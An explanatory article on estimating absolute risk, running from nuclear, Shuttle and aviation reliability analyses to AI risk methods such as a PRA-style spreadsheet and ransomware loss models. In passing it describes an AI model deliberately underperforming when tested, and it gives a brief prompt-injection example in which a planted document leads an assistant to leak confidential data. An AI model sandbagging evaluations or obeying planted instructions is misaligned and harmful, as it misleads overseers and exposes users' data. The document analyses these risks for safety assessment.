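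The NRC's full revision, NUREG-1150, came out in December 1990 and covered five plants. It used more than 15 years of new data, and its results were similar to those of the 1975 study, though the plants looked somewhat safer. The NRC had learned from the complaints about peer review, and in 1989 it set up a committee of American and foreign experts under Herbert Kouts, who had sat on the Lewis committee. The NRC quotes the committee as calling the revision "a good report". The agreement between the two studies is only moderately strong evidence for the number, since they used the same basic method and had two plants in common.

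### Predictions and the accident record

The world's power reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years by the mid-2010s, so the predictions can be compared with the record, although people count the accidents differently. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and the three reactors that melted down at Fukushima in 2011, which can be counted as one event or three.

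Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years, with a 95 percent interval from one per 1,442 to one per 13,548, which excludes one per 20,000. The International Atomic Energy Agency has no public list of nuclear accidents, so they used lists compiled by the Guardian newspaper and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool. In *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, Raju (2016) used a wider count of eight core-damage accidents in a little over 15,000 reactor-years and concluded that the record rules out the industry's calculated frequencies with very high confidence.

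| Estimate | Core melts per reactor-year | Number in 15,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Usual assumption before 1975 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.015 |
| WASH-1400 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.75 |
| Record, Rose and Sweeting | 1 in 3,704 | 4 |
| Record, Raju | About 1 in 1,900 | 8 |

Defenders of the predictions reply that these averages mix very different plants. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that some nuclear experts think such data can't be used to estimate a particular plant's risk, because every reactor is unique. WASH-1400 covered American water-cooled reactors, while Chernobyl was a Soviet design without a Western-style containment. The NRC had also warned against applying the 1975 figure to later plants, because it expected them to be safer.

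The evidence on whether nuclear power has become safer is mixed. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* describes a study which found that events causing more than $20 million of damage became substantially less frequent after Chernobyl, and that their frequency has been fairly constant since. Rose and Sweeting found little or no learning from past accidents, depending on the database. Raju maintains that his conclusion holds under any reasonable assumption about how safety varied between regions and over time.

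The 1975 figure looks more or less wrong depending on which accidents are counted. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the chance of eight accidents would be about one in a million. But if Chernobyl is left out and Fukushima counts once, there are two accidents, and the chance of two or more would be about 17 percent. Under the old assumption of one in a million, that chance would still be only about 1 in 9,000. WASH-1400 was probably several times too optimistic, but the belief it replaced was wrong by a factor of hundreds.

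Predictions for large releases of radioactivity look less accurate than those for core damage. *Exploring the limits* calculates that, at the conservative figure of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, there should have been about 0.1 such releases in the history of nuclear power, but it counts two to four. Fukushima suggests one reason. Rasmussen's team had considered tsunamis but called the risk negligible, because it assumed designers would build coastal plants to withstand the largest waves. At Fukushima, a single wave knocked out the emergency power that several reactors depended on. When one event can disable several backups, a model that multiplies their separate failure rates can be wrong by orders of magnitude.

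### The Space Shuttle

NASA had tried fault trees in the 1960s and backed away from them because the numbers were so uncertain. By the time the shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, people at NASA disagreed widely about the risk. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, reported their estimates in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure meant that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

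The record of earlier rockets did not support that. Of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Allowing for early design errors and unusually careful inspection, Feynman thought a rate a little below 1 in 100 might be possible. NASA officials answered that the shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

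He made his own estimate for the main engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half of that period and three in the second. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more serious failure in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so his estimate was one failure in 500 engine-missions. NASA's managers had also claimed 1 in 100,000 for the engines, while their engineers estimated 1 in 300.

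Managers also treated warning signs as evidence of safety. Before a rubber seal in one of Challenger's booster rockets failed, hot gas had partly eroded seals of the same kind on earlier flights, in one case to a depth of a third of the radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials wrote of "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all.

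Challenger was lost on the shuttle's 25th flight. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, as managers estimated, the chance of a loss by then would have been 1 in 4,000. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been 22 percent. Near the end of the programme, NASA's analysts used a modern risk model to estimate that the risk had been roughly 1 in 10 on early flights and about 1 in 90 on the last ones. The engineers had therefore probably underestimated the early risk by a factor of ten, and the managers by a factor of ten thousand. The managers' number was not based on a model that anyone could inspect or correct.

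### One in a billion flight-hours

Aviation regulators started from the accident record. Older airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them. That gave one accident per 10 million hours from system failures. Regulators then assumed that an airliner has about 100 distinct failures that could each be catastrophic, and shared the total equally among them:

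0.000001 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 0.000000001, or one in a billion per flight-hour.

The limit therefore applies to each kind of catastrophic failure, not to the aircraft as a whole. The figure of 100 is an assumed round number.

No manufacturer can demonstrate such a rate by flying. Reaching 95 percent confidence would require three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers use fault trees and redundancy instead. If one hydraulic system fails once in 10,000 hours, two independent systems both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours, which is still too often. Three independent systems all fail in the same hour once in a trillion hours. The rules also forbid any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

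The assumption that failures are independent is the weak point here too. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 burst over Iowa, and the debris cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. More than 100 people died in the crash landing. Aircraft designers now also have to look for single events that could disable several backups at once.

Regulators do not ask for a failure probability for software. For the most critical software, they require strict development and testing, and the probability calculation covers only the hardware. Engineers can measure how quickly a pump wears out, but a programming error causes a failure every time the triggering conditions arise, in every copy of the program. Running the same code on three computers therefore gives no protection against the error. Writing the program several times helps less than one would hope. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight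 and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance.

### What made the numbers useful, and whether AI is similar

WASH-1400 improved safety before anyone knew whether its total was right. It found that a check valve problem was the largest single contributor to core melts in one of the two reactor types it studied, and by 1978 operators had dealt with the problem in the affected plants. The study also drew attention to the loss of all electrical power, though the NRC did not make a rule about it until 1988. Because the team had written down its assumptions, critics could point to the ones they thought were wrong, though finding them took effort.

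Some of this should carry over to AI fairly easily. A developer can write down the steps between a model and a harm, so that reviewers can dispute a particular step instead of a rating of "low". A ranking of causes can also be right even when the total is far off, as in the pump example.

The absolute numbers depended on conditions that AI meets only in part. Rasmussen's team had failure records for pumps and valves, and WASH-1400 left out sabotage, so it did not have to account for people deliberately causing failures. AI developers can measure how often a filter misses a dangerous request, but attackers look for the requests it misses. Rasmussen's team could also limit its search, because a reactor can release a large amount of radioactivity only if its fuel melts. Some misuse of AI also has a necessary step, such as producing a pathogen in a laboratory, but nobody has identified one that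 all catastrophes from AI would require.

Copies of an AI model, like copies of aviation software, all have the same weaknesses. A trick that gets past one copy will probably get past the others, and a second copy that monitors the first may miss the same things. Multiplying the failure rates of an AI system's safeguards as if they failed independently would therefore underestimate the chance that they all fail.

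Correcting estimates with data is more promising. AI systems are in constant use and produce near misses, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for some contractors for eleven months. The NRC's analysts would have put an event like that through their fault trees and estimated the chance that one of those users had the skill and intention to build a weapon. But the NRC had 15 years between its two studies, and many of the same reactors were still running at the end, whereas developers replace AI models within months. A failure rate measured on one model may therefore be badly out of date for the next. Mythos 5.2, for example, behaved far better in Anthropic's sandbox test than Mythos 5 had less than half a year earlier.

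## How is an absolute risk estimate for an AI system produced?

Analysts quantify AI risk much as Rasmussen's team quantified reactor risk. They list the steps that lead from a hazard to a harm, estimate each one, and combine the results. Hardly any of these steps has a failure record like that of a reactor pump, so the estimates rely heavily on test results and expert judgement.

The main argument for making this effort is that absolute estimates allow comparison. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that a regulator with figures in deaths or dollars a year can compare one AI hazard with another, or with better-understood risks in other industries, and can check the figures against a limit.

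Numerical estimates can also be shown to be wrong, which their proponents count as an advantage. If analysts predict that AI will multiply the damage from some crime by ten and the reported damage stays flat, they have to look for their mistake. Almost no outcome would disprove a forecast that damage will rise "significantly". Checking estimates against outcomes works well for ransomware, because there are many attacks every year, but badly for a catastrophe with a yearly probability of one in 1,000, because decades without one would show little about whether the estimate was right.

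Experts can also use numbers to see where they disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "high" may find that one expects many more attackers while the other expects the same attackers to do more damage. They can then look for evidence on that point.

### Listing hazards and tracing pathways

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) turned the nuclear industry's method into a spreadsheet that guides assessors through a whole AI system. They chose breadth over depth because they think asking the right question often matters more than the quality of the answer.

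Assessors start by recording which version of the system they are examining, what safeguards they assume, and the period the estimate covers, such as one year or five. They then go through a long list of the system's "aspects", which fall under four headings:

- *Capabilities*, such as planning or writing code.
- *Domain knowledge*, such as biochemistry or the psychology of persuasion.
- *Affordances*, meaning the tools and access the system has, such as an unrestricted internet connection.
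- *Impact domains*, the parts of society or nature that could suffer, such as people's health or the power grid.

For each aspect, the assessors imagine the highest level plausible for this system, with everything else unchanged, and ask what harm would become possible. They consider harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something dangerous, and from incompetence, where it fails at something useful. A system that plans well but overlooks side effects could cause harm through a combination of both. In more thorough assessments, they also examine pairs of aspects, because one aspect can make another more dangerous, as when a system with detailed knowledge of hacking also has privileged access to a network.

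The assessors then trace a path between the aspect and a harm, working forward from the system, as in event trees, or backward from the harm, as in fault trees. One of the paper's examples is a company assistant that can add documents to its own reference library. An attacker gets a document with hidden instructions into the library. Weeks later the assistant retrieves it while answering a routine question, follows the instructions, and sends confidential data to an outsider.

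To estimate how likely a path is, the assessors break it into conditional probabilities. In its simplest form the calculation is

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

With invented values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.05, the result is 0.009, or slightly under 1 percent for the period. Assessors can use evidence from other methods to estimate individual steps. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30 percent of attempts, that figure is partial evidence for how likely an attacker is to get past it. Assessors also have to account for repeated attempts, because an attacker who could make ten independent attempts at those odds would get through at least once about 97 percent of the time.

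### The bands and the lookup table

Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to place each scenario in a band for severity and a band for likelihood, because they think exact probabilities would be falsely precise for events without precedent. The six severity bands also have equivalents for harms not shown here, such as lost jobs and environmental damage.

| Severity level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least |
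|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion |

The $40 billion at level 4 looks like a misprint for $400 billion, because the levels around it all equate one death with $10 million.

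Each likelihood band from 1 to 8 covers a factor of ten. Band 0 is for events less likely than one in a trillion, so a scenario with a probability of one in a billion falls in a gap between bands 0 and 1. The spreadsheet then looks up a risk level from 0 to 9.

| Likelihood in the period | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8. Over 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 7. 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
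| 6. 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 5. 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 4. 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3. 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 2. 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1. 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 0. Under 1 in 1 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

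This table is a risk matrix and has the usual faults of one, such as rating a smaller risk above a larger one. It puts a 0.9 percent chance of 400 million deaths at level 7 and a 15 percent chance of 50,000 deaths at level 8. The expected tolls are 3.6 million deaths and 7,500 deaths, so the lower-rated risk is 480 times as large. This happens because the severity bands get wider toward the top. Severity level 5 runs from 3.5 million to 500 million deaths, a factor of about 140.

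The final report card shows the highest risk level for each group of aspects and for the system as a whole. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum so that many small risks could not dilute a large one. A system with one scenario at level 6 therefore gets the same overall score as one with fifty, but a separate table counts the scenarios in each cell.

Teams also record the highest estimate that remains after their members have compared reasoning. If four people put a scenario at likelihood level 4 and the fifth has good reasons for level 5, the team enters level 5. This guards against underestimation, but it makes the score a cautious upper estimate instead of a best guess. A larger team, or one that examines more scenarios, will tend to produce a higher score for the same system, so comparing two systems requires assessments of similar depth.

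The bands in this method give a rough absolute estimate, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 over five years, with 700 to 40,000 deaths". The 0-to-9 score, such as "Level 5", is an ordinal rating. The output log keeps the bands and the reasoning for every scenario, so a reader who has the log can ignore the score.

*Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, a page on the project's website, acknowledges other weaknesses in the method: the probabilities are subjective, the ready-made examples may narrow assessors' thinking, and AI may advance faster than anyone can finish the assessment. When the paper came out, the spreadsheet was still an early version in its first user tests.

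### From an attack scenario to a yearly loss

The non-profit SaferAI, where Murray and most of the co-authors work, has a method that covers fewer scenarios but gives a figure in dollars a year for each. Murray and colleagues describe its six steps.

1. *Choose scenarios.* The team combines types of attacker, target and attack. In cybersecurity its lists gave about 560 combinations, which it cut down by favouring common and realistic ones.
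2. *Build a risk model for each* from the familiar four factors of attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage, with the chance of success split into a chain of steps.
3. *Estimate the baseline*, in which attackers get no significant help from AI.
4. *Choose indicators of AI ability*, so far always benchmark scores.
5. *Estimate the uplift.* Experts say how each quantity in the model would change if attackers had an AI system of a given ability.
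6. *Combine the estimates* into a range for the yearly loss.

The team's model of ransomware attacks on small firms illustrates the third step. In the model, a gang of about ten professionals breaks in through a flaw in a public website, steals data, and then encrypts the firm's files. Murray and colleagues used industry surveys, case reports and an expert reviewer to estimate how often each step of the attack succeeds without AI.

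| Step | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Run malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Map the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spread to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Gather data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keep control from outside | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Send the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypt files and block recovery | 60% | 80% | 90% |

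The attackers need every step, so the analyst multiplies:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where each p is the probability of a step given that the earlier ones succeeded. The most likely values give 6.4 percent. About 30 percent of victims pay a ransom, at $550,000 each, which comes to $165,000 per successful attack on average. Recovery adds about $650,000.

Many of these inputs are informed guesses. To estimate the input for running malicious code, the team used a survey suggesting that around half of companies use advanced detection software, and reasoned that small firms often lack the staff to respond to an alert. It settled on 50 percent, with a range from 20 to 90 percent.

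Some attacks offer alternatives. If an attacker can try several independent ways in and needs only one to work, the formula is

P(success) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

If an attacker has a 30 percent chance of getting in by phishing and an independent 50 percent chance of getting in through a software flaw, trying both gives a 65 percent chance of getting in. If the attacker can try only one, the chance is that of the method chosen.

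When alternative routes share a later step, Murray and colleagues calculate that step only once, because counting it separately for each route would overstate the risk. Suppose that after getting in by either route, the attacker also has to steal an administrator's password, which works 40 percent of the time. The attack's chance of success is then 0.65 × 0.4, or 26 percent. Treating the two routes as separate attacks, with chances of 12 and 20 percent, would give 29.6 percent, because it would allow the attacker two independent attempts at the password.

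Dividing an attack into narrower steps makes each one easier for experts to judge and helps defenders see where the attack is easiest to stop. But a more detailed model can miss attack methods that nobody has listed, which an expert could allow for when estimating the overall chance of "getting in". The team drops steps that would help an attacker but are not necessary, because multiplying by their probabilities would make the estimated chance of success too low.

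### Linking benchmark scores to the model

The team used two benchmarks of 40 tasks each as indicators of AI ability. Cybench contains hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Benchmarks take little effort to run on every new model, whereas an uplift trial takes months and covers only the models available at the time.

The team ranks the tasks by difficulty and picks about five from each set. It then asks experts to suppose that a given task is the hardest an AI system can solve more than nine times in ten. The experts estimate, given full access to such a system, how likely this gang would be to succeed at this step, or how many gangs there would be. Their answers give one estimate for each level of ability, and analysts can interpolate between them. When a new model comes out, analysts look up its score instead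 of assembling the experts again.

This shortcut depends on how well the benchmark represents the step. For example, neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive an employee, so experts have to infer it from how well the AI system solves hacking puzzles. For the small-firm model alone, each expert had to give 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons. Murray and colleagues estimate that a single risk model takes up to a month of part-time work by people with a rare mix of skills.

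### A worked example

The whole calculation fits in a small table when each quantity has one value. All these figures are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Step 1: get in | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Step 2: gain control | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Step 3: spread | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Step 4: encrypt the files | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6% | 10.5% |
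| Successful attacks per year | 60 | 189 |
| Damage per success | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $30 million | $94.5 million |

The loss more than triples even though no single entry doubles, because the changes multiply. There are 1.2 times as many groups, each makes 1.5 times as many attempts, and each attempt is 1.75 times as likely to succeed, so the loss is 3.15 times as large.

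The absolute estimate with AI is $94.5 million a year, and the marginal risk against a world without AI is $64.5 million. Both figures are based on the assumption that every attacker has unrestricted use of an AI system of the given ability, on the grounds that determined criminals can currently get round most safeguards. An estimate for one company's product would need to be adjusted for its safeguards. If these prevented three quarters of the increase, the total would be about $46 million a year.

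Defenders can also use the table to choose which step to target. Because the steps are multiplied together, halving the success rate of any one of them halves the loss, so the best target is the step whose success rate can be halved with the fewest resources.

### Ranges and Monte Carlo sampling

A single figure such as $94.5 million doesn't show how uncertain the inputs are, but combining their extremes overstates the uncertainty. In the small-firm model, using the low value for every step gives a 0.11 percent chance of success, and using the high value for every step gives 43 percent. All nine estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction by that much unless their errors share a cause.

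Murray and colleagues instead turn each expert's answer into a probability distribution. The expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. For probabilities the team fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of attackers it fits a PERT distribution, a version of the same curve with a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b. Its mean is

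(a + 4m + b) / 6.

The mean matters because the possible damage usually extends further above the most likely value than below it. Suppose that in the worked example the average damage per success is most likely $0.5 million but could be anywhere from $0.2 million to $2 million. The mean is then $0.7 million, and the expected yearly loss with AI rises from $94.5 million to about $132 million, even though the most likely value is still $0.5 million.

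A computer then repeats the calculation thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs, a method called Monte Carlo sampling. In each round it picks one expert, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's distributions, and calculates the loss. Three rounds might look like this.

| Groups | Attempts each | Chance of success | Damage per success | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 25 | 8% | $0.4 million | $44 million |
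| 70 | 30 | 12% | $0.6 million | $151 million |
| 60 | 40 | 10% | $0.5 million | $120 million |

After thousands of rounds, the analyst can calculate the average result, the range containing the middle half of the results, or the share of results above a limit such as $100 million.

That last figure reflects epistemic uncertainty about the average yearly loss but not chance variation from year to year. If 20 percent of the sampled results exceed $100 million, the experts put a 20 percent chance on the *average* loss being that high. The chance of losing more than $100 million next year could be quite different, especially if a rare disaster accounts for much of the average. Murray and colleagues mention a second layer of sampling that would separate epistemic uncertainty from chance variation, but they left it out to keep the method simple. They recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

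### Steps that depend on each other

The team stores each calculation as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows point from each quantity to those it affects. The arrows are important when one cause influences several steps.

Suppose a phishing attack has two steps: an employee has to click on a link, and the malware then has to get past the firm's defences. Half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 60 percent of the time, while the rest succeed at each step 20 percent of the time. Skilled attackers then complete both steps 36 percent of the time and unskilled ones 4 percent, so the average success rate is 20 percent. Multiplying the average rates for each step, which are both 40 percent, gives only 16 percent. A network that includes skill as a common cause of success at both steps gives the correct 20 percent.

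The published models use only some of these links. Murray and colleagues, for instance, acknowledge that they do not model how a higher chance of success would attract more attackers. In the worked example, suppose AI is equally likely to be very useful to criminals, with 90 groups and a 15 percent success rate, or not very useful, with 30 groups and a 6 percent success rate. The averages are still 60 groups and 10.5 percent, but the expected loss is about $115 million instead of $94.5 million. Drawing all the values in a round from the same expert captures part of this effect, because an expert who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed more often.

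### Results of the nine cyber models

Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of attack. In the simplest, an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 uses phishing to redirect a company's invoices. In the most complex, a leading state spies on defence and government targets. The other seven are data theft with bought passwords, password theft by a broker who sells them, flooding a bank's website with traffic, ransomware against small firms and against large firms, and sabotage of small and of large electricity companies.

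The team compared the baseline with two levels of AI capability. The first matched the best published scores as of October 2025, which were roughly 55 percent on Cybench and 12.5 percent on BountyBench. The second could solve every task in both benchmarks. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the first level is out of date.

Expected losses rose in seven of the nine models with the AI of October 2025. The largest relative increase was in amateur phishing, where AI helps attackers research victims and write emails tailored to them. Estimated losses were significantly higher again with the stronger AI. The increases came from more attackers in some models, and in others from attempts that were more likely to succeed or did more damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause, partly because a gang that attacks more often is easier for the police to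 find.

These results need a large caveat because a language model made the estimates for eight of the nine models. The team told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different invented security experts, and one human specialist then checked the answers for implausible values. Nine human specialists worked on the remaining model, which covered small-firm ransomware.

The team could compare the human and language model estimates on the small-firm model. The language model's probability estimates were within 6 percent of the humans' on average and never more than 15 percent away. Its estimates for numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together, so the humans' estimate of how much AI adds to total ransomware losses was in some cases more than ten times the language model's. The comparison doesn't show whether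 either estimate was accurate.

The human range was also very lopsided, with at least three quarters of the sampled losses below the mean. A few very high estimates can produce this pattern. If eight experts expect a loss of $30 million and a ninth expects $1 billion, the mean is about $138 million, which none of them estimated.

In two models, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, expected losses fell when attackers used the AI of October 2025. The rationale generated by the language model was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the team found that part of the fall was an artefact of the ranges around the estimates. Suppose the baseline for some quantity is most likely 10, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100. The PERT mean is about 23. If the estimate with AI is most likely 12, with a range from 5 to 20, the mean is about 12. The best guess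 has risen by a fifth, but the mean has almost halved because the second range has no long upper tail.

Comparisons within the models, such as which step of an attack AI helps most, are probably more reliable than the totals, but they also depend mainly on the language model's estimates.

### Other ways to fill in the chain

Some analysts measure cost instead of probability. Murray and colleagues describe a framework by Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) that draws on more than 12,000 real incidents in which attackers tried to use AI. Experts identify bottlenecks, meaning steps that take at least 10 percent of an attack's total resources, and the researchers measure how much AI reduces the cost of each. This gives a simpler measure of uplift, but cost combines time, money and knowledge, which are hard to put on one scale. Calculating an expected loss would also require an estimate of how many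 more attacks the lower costs would cause.

Luca Righetti's *Dual-use AI capabilities and the risk of bioterrorism* (2025) estimates biological risk from the result of a capability test. It supposes, for example, that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. Righetti then estimates how much this would increase the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist.

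An example with invented numbers shows how to turn such a result into expected deaths. Suppose one such graduate attempts an attack every five years, 5 percent of these graduates could make the pathogen, one in ten of those who could make it would start an epidemic, and an epidemic would kill a million people. The yearly probability of an epidemic is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent, and the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. If AI raises the 5 percent to 15, the expected toll becomes 3,000, so the marginal risk is 2,000 deaths a year. If attempts happen only once in 50 years, the marginal risk is 200 deaths a year.

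The historical record slightly constrains the inputs that the test does not supply. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent biological attacks sets an upper bound on the risk. The bound is loose, because fifty years without such an epidemic would rule out a yearly probability much above 6 percent but would be about as likely at 0.1 percent as at 0.3 percent.

### Adding risks across hazards

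Neither of the two methods provides a single figure for the total risk from a model, which somebody deciding whether to release it would like to have. Wisakanto and colleagues report the highest risk level instead of a sum, and they warn that a single figure hides which parts of society would suffer. Murray and colleagues would like a total, but they found that scenarios had to be very specific before experts could estimate them credibly, which left much of the risk uncovered.

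Risks need a common unit before they can be added into a total. Cyber losses are measured in dollars and epidemics in deaths, so the analyst has to assign a dollar value to each death. At $10 million per death, the rate that most of the severity bands imply, an expected toll of 12 deaths a year would add $120 million to the worked example's $94.5 million, and the biological risk would be larger than the cyber risk. At $1 million per death, it would add $12 million and be much smaller than the cyber risk. The top severity band implies a different rate, $800,000 per death, because it equates 500 million deaths with $400 trillion.

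The figures must also refer to the same period and the same baseline. Adding the *total* loss from ransomware to the *extra* deaths from AI-assisted bioterrorism would give a number with no clear meaning. Loss of control over an AI system could not happen without AI, so there is no baseline risk to subtract, and the marginal and absolute risks are the same.

Risk estimates can count the same harm twice when one crime enables another. In the model of the password broker, most of the harm comes later, when other criminals use the passwords for ransomware attacks. Adding that model's estimate to an estimate of all ransomware losses would count those attacks twice. Murray and colleagues' ransomware models avoid this overlap because they include only gangs that break in through a public website. The models' probability of success also excludes the 30 percent chance that a victim pays, because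 the average ransom already includes it.

As with repeated interactions, dependence between hazards doesn't change the expected total, but it can greatly change the chance of a very bad total. Suppose tests of an AI system put the expected loss from each of five hazards at $20 million a year, but for each hazard there is a 10 percent chance that the tests missed abilities that make the true figure $200 million. The expected total is $190 million whether or not the test failures are related. If the tests fail independently for each hazard, the chance that all five estimates are ten times too low, making the true total $1 billion, is one in 100,000. If a single failure affects all five estimates, for instance because the model deliberately underperformed when tested, the chance is one in ten.

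Murray and colleagues expect this common cause to matter more than any other input once analysts include it. In their published models, they assume that the test scores are accurate.

Scenarios that nobody has modelled are the hardest part of an absolute estimate. Kaplan and Garrick wanted a row for them in every risk table. The formula for alternative paths can also include a term for them, which statisticians call a leak, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. A sum over the modelled scenarios therefore omits some of the risk, and if the individual estimates are right, the true risk is higher.

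Scaling up the sum could give a baseline for all cybercrime. If the modelled kinds of attack caused 40 percent of past losses, a modelled baseline of $200 million would suggest $500 million overall. This method doesn't work for the effect of AI. The team picked attacks in which it expected AI to help, so applying the average increase from its nine models to all cybercrime would probably overstate the effect on existing crimes. It would also miss any attack that only becomes possible with AI, because such attacks caused none of the past losses.

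## Why is the likelihood of harm from a new AI system hard to estimate?

A new AI system has no accident record, so its developer has to estimate the likelihood of harm mainly from tests. Tests can measure common failures well but reveal much less about rare ones. Even a very large test may not resemble how people will use the system.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a developer runs n trials of a system and sees no failures. If the trials are independent and each has the same probability p of failing, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce such a record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value they can't rule out satisfies

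(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a developer runs 3,000 trials of a system without a failure, it can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Supporting a limit of one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, and a limit of one in a billion takes about three billion. If one of n trials fails, the limit rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer needs about 4.7 million trials to support a limit of one in a million.

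A test that finds no harmful events gives only an upper bound on their rate. After three million trials without one, the true rate could be zero or just under one in a million. For a system with a billion interactions a year, that could mean no harmful events or about 1,000.

Running three million trials on a chatbot is feasible. Angell and colleagues collected more than three million answers from a single small model by drawing 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. Judging the answers is harder. If an automatic grader misses a whole category of harm, the results will show no harm in that category, however many trials are run.

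Long tasks are much more expensive to repeat. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra break into a simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. Three million such runs would cost about $500 million.

### The argument about very reliable software

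Engineers faced the same problem when computers began to control aircraft. Two papers from 1993 argued that testing could not show that software was as reliable as aviation rules required.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average.

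Extrapolating from progress in debugging does not help much. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes. But by then the remaining bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

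*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) found similar diminishing returns in test data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

They also worked out what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude from a clean record. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

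t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds of another thousand. By the same formula, an observer who wants to be 99 percent sure of a year without failure must already have seen 99 such years. Someone who starts with a strong belief in the system can claim more, but most of the confidence then comes from that belief. In one example, an engineer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim even odds of a million hours without failure essentially has to believe in those odds before the test begins.

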